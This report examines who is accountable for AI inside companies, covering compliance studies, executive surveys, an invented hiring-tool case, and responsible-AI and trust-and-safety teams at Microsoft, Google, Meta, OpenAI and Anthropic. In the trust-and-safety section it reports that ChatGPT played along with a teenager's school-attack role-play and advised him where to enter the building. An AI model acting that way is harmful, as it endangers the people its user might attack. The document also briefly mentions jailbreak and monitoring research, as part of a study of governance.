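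Some of them said that departments did not want to be responsible for AI compliance and thought another department should handle it. The departments especially disliked keeping the documentation, which they saw as a distraction from their real work. Compliance teams were often cut off from the operations they were supposed to oversee. Ten of the 15 described isolated departments or poor communication, and ten wanted clearer lines of responsibility.

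Responsibility also tended to shift outside the company. Ten interviewees said they had to trust that other companies complied, and some felt that even visiting a supplier's offices would not confirm it. Staff in non-technical jobs, such as marketing, tended to think the supplier or the compliance department was accountable, although the AI Act also places duties on companies that use high-risk systems.

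Interviewees said that the people responsible for doing the assessments often had bonuses that depended on objectives such as obtaining a certificate, which gave them a reason to make sure the assessments passed.

The study is small, and the interviewees worked mainly in IT, security and data analysis. None worked in legal, privacy or compliance, so the description of compliance teams as cut off comes entirely from people outside those teams. But only 15% of respondents to the IAPP's survey named an isolated AI governance team as a challenge. The two studies asked different questions, but people who run a governance programme may well overestimate how connected it is, and their colleagues may underestimate it.

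Companies made up of many semi-independent businesses can also have difficulty checking whether each one follows company-wide AI rules. *An Adaptive Responsible AI Governance Framework for Decentralized Organizations*, by Stanford researchers and staff of the luxury-goods company LVMH, is a case study of one multinational group with more than 50 business units. Between June 2024 and May 2025, they interviewed people in legal, technical and management roles, collected written answers and reviewed documents. The group's responsible AI charter formally applied to every unit, but during 2024 the group was still developing a way to check whether units followed it.

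The study found that high-risk projects often had no single escalation path, meaning no agreed chain of people to whom a worried employee could take a problem. Units might deal with an incident themselves without telling the rest of the group, so one unit could go on using a forecasting tool after another had discovered that it failed in a certain way.

The paper proposes that the group define roles at both levels and provide a checklist for spotting high-risk uses, while each unit remains responsible for monitoring its own systems and reporting incidents. Nobody has yet shown that this works better, and the evidence comes from one group and the systems it developed internally. Bought tools could be harder to track, since a unit can start using one without help from the group's engineers.

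### What boards and executives believe

Directors and executives sometimes disagree about how clear it is who is responsible for AI. Pearl Meyer, a firm that advises companies on executive pay and leadership, ran two surveys in 2026 that are often quoted on this point.

The first, Pearl Meyer's *While AI Is Advancing, Leadership Systems Are Not* (2026), surveyed 108 people in February and March. Among directors, 45% placed AI with the chief officers and another 45% with the level just below them. Among the chief officers themselves, 32% chose the chief officers, 22% chose the level just below, 27% chose business leaders, and 17% chose the heads of functions such as HR, finance and legal.

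These figures are weak evidence of a sharp disagreement, because only 11 directors took part and each 45% represents five people. Directors were asked which level needed the most attention and capability to manage AI, so one could answer "business leaders" because those leaders need the most help, and still think that the chief executive owns the risk.

BCG's *Split Decisions* (2026), a larger survey with 625 respondents in March, found less conflict. Most directors and chief executives thought AI strategy should belong to the executive leadership team, and fewer than 10% of either group wanted a chief AI officer to lead it. But 47% of chief executives said they were leading the implementation themselves, and 39% of directors also said the chief executive was leading it. These figures exclude other executives, the group that disagreed with directors in Pearl Meyer's survey.

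Pearl Meyer asked about ownership more directly in the second survey, *AI Execution Puts Executive Confidence to the Test* (2026), which covered 116 people in May and June. 53% of directors and 57% of respondents below the chief officers said their organisation consistently had clear executive ownership of AI-related decisions, compared with 34% of chief officers. The groups were again small, with about 20 directors and 35 chief officers.

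Oddly, the chief officers who would own these decisions were the least sure that anyone did. Gerut (2026), in *Companies are spending trillions on AI*, suggests that they are closer to the difficulties of putting AI into practice. Another possibility is that managers lower down see a name on an organisation chart and assume that person owns the decision, while executives know which decisions they are still arguing about. Few companies seem to be settling those arguments. Asked for the most significant changes AI was causing, 42% of survey respondents named data governance and infrastructure, and 11% named decision rights and accountability.

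Pearl Meyer recommends that companies establish who owns AI decisions before they invest more. But Peter Thies, one of its managing directors, gave a benign explanation for why executives worry less about ownership than directors do. He told Gerut (2026), in *Boards say the C-suite owns AI strategy. The C-suite doesn’t agree*, that "a lot of people actually have something to do with it". On this view, people in the company really do share responsibility for AI, and directors mistake this for a lack of ownership because they see the company from outside.

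Thies's reply is reasonable for AI as a whole, since no executive could sensibly be responsible for every use of it in finance, hiring and customer service, just as no executive is responsible for every use of spreadsheets. The reply is weaker for a single tool. Several departments can share the work of checking the tool, but the company still needs to know who may approve it and who must act when it fails.

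### A business unit buys a recruitment tool

Suppose the invented software company from the start of this report finds a customer for its hiring model, which marks down applicants over fifty for one kind of job. The customer is a parcel company with 6,000 employees. Its five-person privacy office leads AI governance and reports to the general counsel, and company policy requires a review of every AI tool before purchase.

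The depot division needs 300 drivers before Christmas and expects 5,000 applications. Its head of recruitment asks to buy the ranking tool, and the division's director agrees to pay for it. The request form covers the price, the data the tool will use and the date the division needs it. Nobody has to write down what would happen to a good applicant whom the tool ranked badly, or who would be responsible.

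**Review.** Everyone involved in the review does their job well. A privacy analyst confirms that the supplier stores applications securely in an approved country and deletes them after six months. A security engineer checks the supplier's certificates and decides who may log in. A lawyer adds a clause in which the supplier promises to obey discrimination law, and IT connects the tool to the company's systems.

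The supplier's documents mention a test for unfair rejections, but nobody asks whether the supplier finished it, and nobody tries the tool on last year's applicants. The privacy analyst doesn't know how to run such a test, and the security engineer is looking for other faults. The recruitment team assumes the privacy office has dealt with fairness because that office is in charge of AI.

After the four reviewers approve their own parts, a purchasing manager signs the contract, but no manager has looked at the remaining risk of unfair rejections and decided to accept it. A committee like Randstad's could have made that decision if someone had sent it the case.

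**Use.** The division's director tells recruiters to interview only the 600 applicants whom the tool ranks highest. One recruiter notices that hardly any of them are over fifty. The recruiter can add an applicant to the list but cannot change the cut-off. The recruiter mentions the pattern to the head of recruitment, who still has to find drivers for 180 vans and does not act on the report. No department is responsible for comparing the tool's results by age after the company buys it.

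In January, a rejected applicant with twenty years of driving experience writes to the careers address, and an HR assistant sends the standard reply. A second applicant asks the privacy office for a copy of their data, and the office sends it on time and closes the case. A third hires a solicitor, who writes to the legal department. A lawyer there treats the letter as an isolated dispute and asks the supplier for an explanation. Nobody connects the three complaints with each other or with what the recruiter saw.

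When the lawyer eventually suggests suspending the tool, it is unclear who can order the suspension. IT could disconnect the tool in minutes but wants an instruction. The privacy office can refuse to approve a new tool, but the policy gives it no power to withdraw an approval. The division's director has that power but needs another 100 drivers by March. The lawyer asks the general counsel, who asks the chief executive.

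Houlihan argues in *What AI governance demands of the teams putting it into practice* that a company should connect each use of AI to a responsible owner, a risk assessment and evidence for its approval. The parcel company had parts of an assessment and some evidence, but no owner. It could have made the division's director the risk owner and required a signature accepting the remaining risk. That might at least have prompted someone to ask about the unfinished test.

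An owner would not have solved everything, because the director still wanted the drivers. Schellman's *The Enterprise Accountability Gap* (2026) reports that most large companies have a sense of who owns AI risk, but few know what happens when the risk becomes an incident. Schellman sells AI audits, so it has an interest in finding such gaps, but this one is easy to see in the example. The parcel company also needed one place to collect complaints about the tool, and someone outside the depot division who could suspend the tool. The general counsel is an obvious candidate, but might hesitate to do so during a dispute for fear that it would look like an admission.

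## Ethics and responsible-AI teams in technology companies

The parcel company had nobody whose job was to ask whether a tool treated people fairly. Large technology companies began hiring people to do this in the late 2010s, mostly on AI ethics or responsible-AI teams. These teams' influence depends largely on how the company responds when their advice would delay a launch.

### How Microsoft organises the work

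Microsoft has described its arrangements in unusual detail, though almost all of the evidence comes from the company itself. Microsoft says it launched the Aether Committee in 2017, with researchers, engineers and policy experts, to work on responsible-AI issues and help draft the principles the company adopted in 2018. It later created the Office of Responsible AI to coordinate the work. According to Microsoft's training material, the office writes company-wide rules, helps staff and customers apply them, reviews sensitive cases and works on public policy. The office developed within the legal and corporate affairs department rather than in a product group, which should keep its budget out of product managers' control.

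Microsoft uses a hub-and-spoke arrangement, and its *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) describes the roles within each group. A corporate vice president is accountable for following the responsible-AI rules. A "Division Lead" runs the process and keeps the vice president informed, and "Lead Responsible AI Champs" help teams carry out the procedures. Employees can also turn to colleagues who serve as ordinary champions. The World Economic Forum's *How global tech companies can champion ethical AI* (2020) describes these champions' job as "awareness, advice, assistance and escalation". Microsoft already had champions for security and open-source software.

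The vice presidents sit on the Responsible AI Council, which meets every quarter under Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott. In the three lines model, the vice presidents are in the first line and the Office of Responsible AI is in the second. This makes people with real power accountable, but they may also be the people who most want to launch, like the product manager in the invented hiring case.

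### How a product reaches the reviewers

At Microsoft, most products enter review through a form. Employees answer a few factual questions about what they are building, and software assigns requirements that fit the level of risk, according to the company's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026). Between July 2025 and June 2026, Microsoft reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features before release, compared with more than 1,300 cases in 2024.

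Some automatic sorting is hard to avoid at almost 50 cases a week. But it means the people who want to launch supply the answers that determine how much scrutiny they get. Microsoft added quality checks when it introduced the new sorting rules.

Microsoft gives some products a closer check, called a Sensitive Uses review. A product qualifies if its foreseeable use or misuse could seriously affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause significant physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. The invented hiring model would meet the first criterion. The reviewers received more than 450 cases in the year to June 2026, out of about 1,900 since 2019. More than 30% of the recent cases involved agents (AI systems that carry out tasks themselves) or similar products. Nearly 30% were custom systems for particular customers, so much of the work concerns sales as well as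 Microsoft's own products.

Microsoft's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* submission explains that the office also defines "restricted uses", which carry specific limits on development or deployment. When Microsoft deploys another company's AI application, it prohibits restricted uses and sends sensitive ones for review.

Microsoft's *Put responsible AI frameworks in action*, an undated training page that seems to describe an earlier version of the process, follows one case from start to finish. A law enforcement agency wanted to use face recognition to check drivers' identities at traffic stops, speed up check-in at prisons, and verify prisoners' identities as they moved around inside. A Microsoft employee entered all three uses in a central reporting tool, which sent them to the local champion. The champion gathered the facts with the Office of Responsible AI, the sales team and the customer,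 then took the proposed uses to a working group of the Aether Committee.

The working group decided that Microsoft would not support the traffic stops, because the technology was not mature enough to prevent serious harm when it made mistakes. The customer dropped that idea. The group allowed a trial of the two prison uses, on condition that people kept control of the system, the customer trained its staff, and the customer came back to Microsoft before going any further.

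### What the reviewers can require

A Sensitive Uses review produces requirements that often go beyond the company's general rules. The reviewers include engineers, lawyers, social scientists and security specialists, and they can consult human rights and privacy experts elsewhere in the company.

One of their cases was Smart Impression, a tool that drafts the summary at the end of a radiologist's report. The main danger was a draft that did not match the radiologist's findings. To meet the reviewers' requirements, the product team left the tool off by default and made radiologists approve each draft before it could enter a patient's record. Microsoft first tried it on 40,000 reports with more than 100 radiologists. By the end of a later public trial, radiologists were accepting half the drafts unchanged. That could mean the drafts were good, or that busy radiologists had started to trust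 them too readily.

Copilot Cowork, an agent that can send emails and manage calendars, went through the same kind of review in 2026. It asks for approval before it sends or changes anything, unless the user has already given permission, and it refuses to evaluate individual employees' performance. Copilot Health, which answers medical questions, now asks follow-up questions because users often leave out important details, such as a recent long flight when they describe calf pain. Microsoft credits the product teams with these safeguards, so it is hard to tell which ones the reviewers had to insist on.

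According to the training page, if a product team disagrees, the case can go from the champion to the working group and then to the full Aether Committee, which advises the senior leadership team. The senior leaders decide novel, high-impact cases. The names of the bodies may have changed since, but under this arrangement the specialists have the most power in routine cases, where precedent exists and executives have little reason to step in. In the hardest cases, the specialists advise the senior leaders, who make the decision and are also responsible for the company's revenue.

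According to the same page, Microsoft has at times advised teams not to proceed with a project. The traffic-stop case shows that such advice can cost the company business. But that case involved only one customer's request, and a flagship product with a public launch date would be a much harder test of the company's willingness to follow such advice.

### Google and Meta

According to Google's *Progress Report* (2026), a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind, its main AI laboratory, approves model releases. Products built on those models go through central reviews by risk experts and several other launch forums. A separate council of senior managers and Alphabet board members makes recommendations about the long-term risks of very advanced AI. Google describes its approach to responsible AI as "fully embedded" in research and product development.

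Google seems to have no exact equivalent of Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's Chief Responsible AI Officer. Two vice presidents signed *Our 2026 Responsible AI Progress Report* (Richardson and King, 2026), which announced Google's report: Laurie Richardson, who runs trust and safety at Google, and Helen King, who runs responsibility at Google DeepMind. A forum that approves releases has, at least on paper, a decision right that many ethics teams have lacked, though its independence depends on who its members are.

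Meta relies less on a central specialist team. Its Frontier AI Framework, published in February 2025, describes risk assessment for its most advanced models as joint work by company leaders and people from areas such as engineering, product management, law and policy. NPR reported in May 2025 that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of risk assessments for changes to its apps. Product teams would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an immediate decision. Meta said that people would still handle new and complex issues. The plan would automate more of the process than Microsoft's form, which uses software to decide what a team must do before people review the result.

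### What people inside the teams reported

Company documents describe how reviews are supposed to work. In four field studies published between 2019 and 2023, people who did this kind of work described a much less orderly process. Their accounts mostly cover the period before companies rushed to build products on large language models, so they are better read as history than as a guide to any company today.

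Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019) studied "ethics owners", the people in charge of ethics at Silicon Valley companies. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) summarises the study as finding that ethics owners' work conflicts with three beliefs common in the industry: that problems have technical solutions, that talent decides who succeeds, and that the market should settle what companies do. To be heard, ethics owners have to argue in terms of these beliefs, even when the problem they are raising is one that the market rewards.

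*Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, based on interviews in late 2019 with 26 people from 19 organisations, shows how informal responsible-AI work still was. Fourteen of them did this work alone rather than in a team, and 11 did it in addition to their official jobs. They most often described organisations that acted only under outside pressure, especially from the press. Some had learned to use this pressure by asking in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, found out. In several cases, a company created a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in models about to be released. One recommendation from a workshop on the early findings was to let people at different levels veto a project.

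By 2022, more companies had official ethics teams, but the teams still had little authority. Ali and colleagues, who observed industry events that year, interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former ethics workers at technology companies. Product teams were usually friendly and agreed that ethics mattered, but said they had to launch their products. Product managers controlled the time and money needed to test a model or replace a faulty dataset, and senior managers had little reason to back an ethics team that was delaying a product.

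The ethics workers therefore had to persuade people. One found out who had the most influence in each product team before presenting results. Another avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and offered to help make "a better product". They did best when a team consulted them at the design stage, but many teams came to them just before launch, when a serious change would be expensive. Engineers also wanted a number to aim for and asked whether a fairness score of 80% or 85% would do, but often there was no good answer.

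An ethics worker's success depended on whom they happened to know, and frequent reorganisations broke up those relationships. One intern had three bosses in three months. Academics had repeatedly criticised one director's part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms. The director, who did not work on ethics, told the researchers that he had never needed the company's fairness team because launches already had their own reviews.

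Deng, Yildirim and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Practices and Opportunities for Cross-functional Collaboration around AI Fairness in Industry*, studied how people in different jobs work together on fairness. They interviewed 17 people and then held five workshops, reaching 23 practitioners from 17 companies in all. Much of the work involved getting colleagues to agree on what they were measuring, because data scientists tended to judge a model by its outputs, while designers and product managers thought about the people using it.

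Some practitioners also attached fairness to procedures their companies already enforced, which the researchers call "piggybacking". After one company repeatedly rejected a fairness checklist, a data scientist there persuaded the privacy team to add a few fairness questions to a form that every product team had to complete before launch. A product manager began scoring products on fairness from 1 to 10, reasoning that engineers "just don't like low scores". Both methods worked to some extent, but people worried that the scores missed much of what fairness means, and the data scientist doubted that relying on the privacy team could last.

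These efforts could burden the people who made them. In most of the companies Deng and colleagues heard about, annual evaluations did not count fairness work. One engineer wrote training material in their spare time, and it later became standard for new employees. In a more serious case described by Ali and colleagues, a man who had started his company's AI ethics work left because he expected to be the one to discover a serious problem near launch, and he saw no protection for himself if he had to become a whistleblower. Many interviewees thought people from marginalised groups faced more of this pressure, partly because they were often the most committed to the work.

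The studies share a weakness in that they mostly record one side of an argument. The researchers found many participants through personal contacts and referrals, and people frustrated with their employer may be more willing to talk. But Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people for their 25 interviews, and many refused because of confidentiality agreements or advice from company lawyers, so some of the worst experiences may also be missing.

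Later interviews partly revise this picture. The central teams in *Making the Right Thing* (2025) could decide which AI ideas their companies pursued, a power that few of the earlier interviewees seem to have had. But McCormack and colleagues found in the same year that departments were still trying to pass responsibility for AI compliance to one another. Neither study returned to the same companies, so neither can show whether any particular team gained authority.

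### Four teams that companies broke up

Between 2020 and 2023, four well-known teams lost their leaders, their staff or their existence.

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell co-led Google's Ethical AI team, which was part of the company's research division. In late 2020, managers told Gebru to withdraw a paper on the dangers of large language models or remove the names of its Google authors. Gebru set conditions for staying. Google said it had accepted her resignation, while Gebru said the company had fired her. Google fired Mitchell in February 2021, saying she had moved confidential files out of the company. Google kept the team and put it, along with other responsible-AI researchers, under a vice president, Marian Croak. Many of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed cited Gebru's departure as evidence of the risks in their field.

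Twitter's machine-learning ethics team worked within engineering under Rumman Chowdhury, who co-wrote *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*. In 2021 the team tested the site's photo-cropping software and found that it slightly favoured white people over Black people, and women over men. Twitter published the result and largely stopped cropping photos automatically. In November 2022, days after Elon Musk bought the company, Twitter dismissed about half of its staff, including almost the whole ethics team, and did not announce a new one. Musk said the company was losing more than $4 million a day.

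Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI wrote the rules, and a separate Ethics and Society team helped designers and engineers work out how they applied to a product. The newsletter Platformer reported that the team had about 30 people in 2020, that a reorganisation in October 2022 moved most of them into product groups, and that Microsoft laid off the few who remained in March 2023. Microsoft replied that it had increased the number of people working on responsible AI in its product teams and in the office. Platformer also obtained a recording in which a vice president told the team that Scott and the chief executive, Satya Nadella, were pressing hard to get OpenAI's latest models to customers quickly. Scott also co-leads the council that oversees responsible AI, so he can be pressing for a quick release while supervising the people who might delay it.

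Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023, as The Information first reported. Most of the staff joined the group building generative AI products, and others went to the AI infrastructure group. Meta said it would continue to invest in responsible AI and that the change would bring the staff closer to product development.

Meta's explanation may be valid. Ali and colleagues' interviewees complained that product teams came to them too late, and embedding specialists in those teams can fix that, though it usually makes the specialists less independent. OpenAI has since moved safety staff between teams in its own reorganisations. When a company announces that responsible AI is now everyone's job, it is useful to ask whether anyone who can object still reports to someone outside the product group.

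### Are the teams for show?

Critics call these teams "ethics washing", meaning that they exist to make a company look more concerned about its technology than it is. The closures give this some support. Companies published principles and gave talks about their ethics research, then cut the staff or split them up among other teams when money was short or a competitor was moving fast. According to the interviews, many teams could influence colleagues only by winning them over personally.

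Defenders of these teams answer that much of the teams' work is invisible to outsiders. When a reviewer persuades engineers to drop a feature, there is no faulty product for a journalist to find, and confidentiality agreements may stop the reviewer from talking about it. Outsiders could see the change to Twitter's cropping software, but they know about the fairness questions on the privacy form only because a data scientist described them to researchers.

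Ali and colleagues take a position between the two. They borrow the term "decoupling" from research on organisations, where it covers two failures. Staff may ignore a company's policy, or they may follow it carefully without achieving its purpose. Microsoft's 2,500 reviews are good evidence against the first failure, since a company would hardly run a process on that scale and ignore it entirely, but they are not much evidence that the process achieves its purpose.

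The cases above suggest that ethics teams do influence products, but they also fit the criticism that the teams do so only when the change is easy, such as having radiologists approve a draft, turning down one police contract, or dropping an idea that nobody has started to build. Examples of a responsible-AI team stopping an important product shortly before launch, against the wishes of the executive in charge, are much harder to find. Such cases may be rare, or companies may keep them secret. Microsoft's programme for emerging technologies, launched in 2025 to advise teams before formal rules exist, could also make such late interventions less necessary.

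The number of reviews and the case studies a company picks for its own report can't settle the matter. Better evidence would be the share of reviews that ended in a substantial change, a delay or a refusal, with major products counted separately from small ones. A dated list of what reviewers asked for would also help, because an outside auditor could compare it with what the company released. Ali and colleagues cite a survey in which 80% of algorithm auditors had made recommendations that nobody carried out. That figure doesn't measure how often recommendations were ignored, since it would include an auditor whose client ignored only one in fifty.

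A record of overruled objections would be even more informative, especially if it showed who overruled them and what later happened to the person who objected. A team that is never overruled may be very persuasive, or it may have learned to raise only the objections it can win.

A company that breaks up its team and moves the specialists into product groups could also test the effect by comparing similar products before and after the move. It could check whether reviewers still asked for costly changes and whether engineers still made them. If reviewers asked for fewer such changes and users reported no more harm than before, the company could reasonably say that specialists were catching problems earlier. The critics would have a much stronger case if complaints rose as requests fell.

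## Trust and safety teams

Trust and safety teams do most of their work after a launch, when the public is using the product and some people are abusing it, whereas ethics teams do most of theirs before. Trust and safety teams have the authority to close abusers' accounts, and they use it constantly. They have much less power over steps with greater consequences for the company, such as changing the product or telling the police about a customer.

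### From a rule to a closed account

A trust and safety team's work starts with usage rules. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, bans the use of its products for threats, terrorism and weapons development, among other things. Staff have to turn such a ban into instructions precise enough for a reviewer to distinguish a novelist writing about a bombing from someone planning one.

Software does most of the detecting because nobody could read every conversation. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) lists classifiers (programs that sort content into categories), reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares files with digital fingerprints of known material. Users and outsiders can also report violations, according to OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation*.

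A person then reviews what the software flagged. The reviewer looks at the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time, since an alarming sentence may come from a film script. The reviewer can dismiss the case, find a violation or pass it up for closer study. For a serious violation, OpenAI disables the account, may ban the user's other accounts and tries to stop the user from opening new ones. The user can appeal.

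Companies need investigators to deal with organised abuse, because a single account seldom shows who is behind it. A lead from WhatsApp led OpenAI to a Cambodia-based operation that used ChatGPT for investment, romance and gambling scams and to impersonate law enforcement, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026). OpenAI later shared further warning signs with other companies and the authorities. Companies need to share such information because, as OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) points out, abusers seldom keep to one platform and may use several AI models. Investigators also benefit when abusers are careless. The people behind one influence operation in OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) had ChatGPT polish their work reports, which revealed how they thought about their own security.

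Routine detection produces far more cases than investigation does. OpenAI made 126,597 reports, about 700 a day, to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearing house for child sexual exploitation, between January and June 2026, according to its *Trust & transparency*. In the 20 months to October 2025, the company disrupted and reported just over 40 abusive networks, about two a month, according to its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). More software and reviewers can handle more reports, but the number of networks a company finds probably depends on how many experienced investigators it employs.

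Finally, the company can change the product to make the same abuse harder. On 30 October 2026, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would give less detail about past mass attacks, even when the information is available on other websites, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). ChatGPT would also answer more cautiously when a user's recent chats showed warning signs of violence. The limits on past attacks apply whatever the user's reason for asking, so historians will also get less detailed answers.

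### When the product writes the content

Trust and safety developed at online marketplaces and social networks, where users supplied the content and the company chose what to remove. A reviewer at Facebook, for example, looked at a user's post, often because another user had complained about it, and deleted it or left it up.

Chatbot conversations have few bystanders to complain about them, so the company depends on its own software to search exchanges that users may think of as private. The company's model also writes half of each conversation. Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*, which relays reporting by the Wall Street Journal, describes a teenager in Texas who asked ChatGPT to role-play an attack on his school. He uploaded a map of the school and pictures of himself with a gun. ChatGPT reportedly played along for hours and advised him where to enter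 the building. OpenAI had to decide what to do about the teenager, as a social network would have, and also work out why its product had helped him.

Companies that offer chatbots therefore need rules for the model as well as for users. OpenAI publishes its principles for model behaviour in its Model Spec. Reuters reported in August 2025 that Meta's internal chatbot standards, which ran to more than 200 pages, allowed "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had all approved the standards, but this shared approval didn't stop a rule that almost any one of them should have rejected. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, called those passages mistakes and removed them after Reuters asked about them.

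At OpenAI, a research team called "model policy" did some of this work. The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team* reports that Andrea Vallone founded the team and led research on how models should respond to users who show signs of emotional dependency or mental illness. A social network might cover users in distress in a few pages of its reviewers' manual, but the policy became a research problem at OpenAI because a rule about what the model should write has little effect until researchers train the model to follow it.

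OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health experts in late 2025 to improve these replies, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety claims and alleged harm to minors*. OpenAI said unsatisfactory replies fell by 65% to 80%. The company chose the test and defined "unsatisfactory", so the figure is better evidence that the replies changed than that harm to users fell.

### Where companies put the work

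A trust and safety team can sit in operations, product, legal and policy, security or research, and each department favours a different part of the job. An operations department can work through a long queue consistently, but reviewers who have a minute for each case may miss a pattern that runs across fifty of them. A product department can fix a fault quickly, though its managers usually want more people to use the product for longer. Lawyers and policy staff think about privacy, liability and relations with governments. Security staff are used to opponents who plan and adapt, but they may have less to offer a lonely user. Researchers can change how a model behaves, but they usually work further from individual cases.

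OpenAI splits trust and safety work across teams. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, has said that the Intelligence and Investigations team and the legal department both report to him (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). The model policy team was part of research. WIRED reported in November 2025 that Vallone was leaving and that the team would temporarily report to Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems. Heidecke left in July 2026, when OpenAI put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*.

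If model policy work stayed with the other safety teams, the people who investigate users and the people who shape the model's replies now report to different executives. An investigator who found that ChatGPT had played along with a user's violent fantasy could recommend action against the user, but would need another division to correct the model.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives more of this work to a single team. Its Safeguards team combines policy, enforcement, product, data science, threat intelligence and engineering staff, according to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude*. They write usage policies, influence how the company trains its models, test for harmful output and enforce the rules while people use Claude. Such a team can also look for weak points in its own rules before and after releases. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* describes in-depth tests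 that Safeguards runs with outside experts on particular policy topics.

Anthropic's Threat Intelligence team works with the rest of Safeguards on real cases of misuse. Its investigators establish what an abuser was doing, identify who was responsible where the evidence allows, and ban the accounts, according to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*. RSA Conference's speaker profile *Jacob Klein* says they also look for new ways to get around Anthropic's own protections. Klein, who leads the team, previously built the trust and safety organisation at the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, so some methods from trust and safety have come to AI with the people who used them.

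In 2025 Anthropic added a Safeguards research team to study monitoring and jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules. The researchers work closely with the larger Safeguards organisation, which builds the protections and maintains the policies. This should let engineers learn quickly what investigators discover. But Safeguards both operates controls and tests them, which mixes first-line and second-line work, so someone outside the team still needs to check whether the protections work.

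### Employees who write rules, contractors who apply them

On large platforms, the people who write the content rules and the people who apply them often work for different companies. Facebook's employees wrote its rules, but Paul Barrett of New York University found in 2020 that outside firms employed most of the roughly 15,000 people who reviewed content for Facebook and Instagram. Casey Newton reported in The Verge in 2019 that Facebook set a 95% accuracy target for contracted reviewers at a site in Phoenix and had its own staff check a sample of their decisions.

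This splits responsibility much as the invented hiring case did. The reviewer has a duty to apply the rule and answers for mistakes through the accuracy score, but has no power to change it. The employee who can change the rule may see few of the cases it produces. Because the score measures agreement with the rule, a reviewer who correctly sees that a rule produces bad decisions will score worse for acting on that judgment. A company can fix this only by giving reviewers a way to report bad rules and requiring an employee to respond to the reports.

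Outsourcing also shifts some of the harm onto the moderators. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by moderators who said the work had damaged their mental health. Barrett recommended that social media companies hire moderators directly, which would cost more but put the people who see the worst material closer to the people who can act on it.

AI developers also use contractors to label the examples that train detection software. Time reported in January 2023 that Kenyan workers for the outsourcing firm Sama had earned less than $2 an hour labelling descriptions of violence and sexual abuse for OpenAI. A wrong label can influence a filter that the company applies to everyone, whereas a wrong decision about a Facebook post affects only that post. It would also be very hard to trace the filter's errors back to the person who chose the label. OpenAI calls the people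 who review flagged conversations "trained personnel", a term that could cover employees and contractors.

The best public figures on staffing come from reports required by the EU's Digital Services Act. The largest platforms must report how many people review content in each EU language, and they must also have an independent compliance function. From the first reports, in 2023, Reuters gave totals of 16,974 people for YouTube, 6,125 for TikTok and 2,294 for X. The totals don't show how many of the reviewers were contractors. OpenAI also publishes reports under the Act, and in 2024 it described its moderation as a mix of algorithms and people.

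### Who can overrule an investigator

In June 2025 OpenAI's software flagged a ChatGPT user for "gun violence activity and planning", according to a lawsuit that Bond quotes. OpenAI closed the account. According to Mint, some employees thought the messages pointed to real violence and wanted to alert the police, but the company's leaders decided not to. The user opened a second account, which OpenAI says it discovered only after the user allegedly killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. Six of them died at a school.

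OpenAI's public description of the process had suggested that reviewers had more say. Gizmodo's *OpenAI gives us a glimpse of how it monitors for misuse* summarised it as allowing a human reviewer who judged someone an imminent threat to report that person to law enforcement. In the Tumbler Ridge case, the staff who saw a threat evidently needed their leaders to agree to a report, though they seem to have had no such trouble getting the user's account closed. OpenAI loses one customer when it bans a user, while a report to the police reveals private conversations and may be wrong.

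The disagreement went beyond one user. At a meeting in the summer of 2025, staff from investigations, operations, product policy and legal reviewed about ten cases to decide when OpenAI should contact the police. The investigators reportedly wanted far more than the usual 15 to 30 referrals a year. The legal team argued for more privacy, in line with views Sam Altman, the chief executive, had expressed inside the company. OpenAI also worried about the distress that an unannounced police visit could cause a young person and their family.

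The privacy argument has some merit. OpenAI had reported a student in Tennessee who seemed to be planning a school shooting, but it did not report the Texas teenager, who has committed no violence that employees know of. The leaders may have judged the case correctly, or they may have been lucky. Either way, the case doesn't show that the people furthest from the evidence should make the decision.

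After the shooting, OpenAI changed its rules. It told the Canadian government that it would now report the same account, and that a user could meet its criteria without mentioning a target, method or time, according to BetaKit's *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure*. In the third quarter of 2026 the company made more than 200 referrals by its own count, more than 25 times the earlier rate. OpenAI gave no breakdown, so it is unclear how many of those people were dangerous. The increase suggests that the investigators largely won their argument, though only after a mass killing, a wave of lawsuits and a threat of legislation from Canada's justice minister.

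Who overruled them is still disputed. Thirty complaints in September 2026 allege that it was the global affairs team, which handles public relations and politics under Chris Lehane. One alleges "on information and belief" that Lehane or someone in Lehane's chain of command made the decision and that Altman ratified it. The phrase means that the plaintiffs believe the claim but don't assert direct knowledge. Kwon called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the original decision or that the investigators reported to Lehane, and denied that public relations played any part. Kwon's statement, as Bond quotes it, does not identify who made the decision. If Kwon is right, the investigators still shared an executive with the lawyers who favoured fewer referrals.

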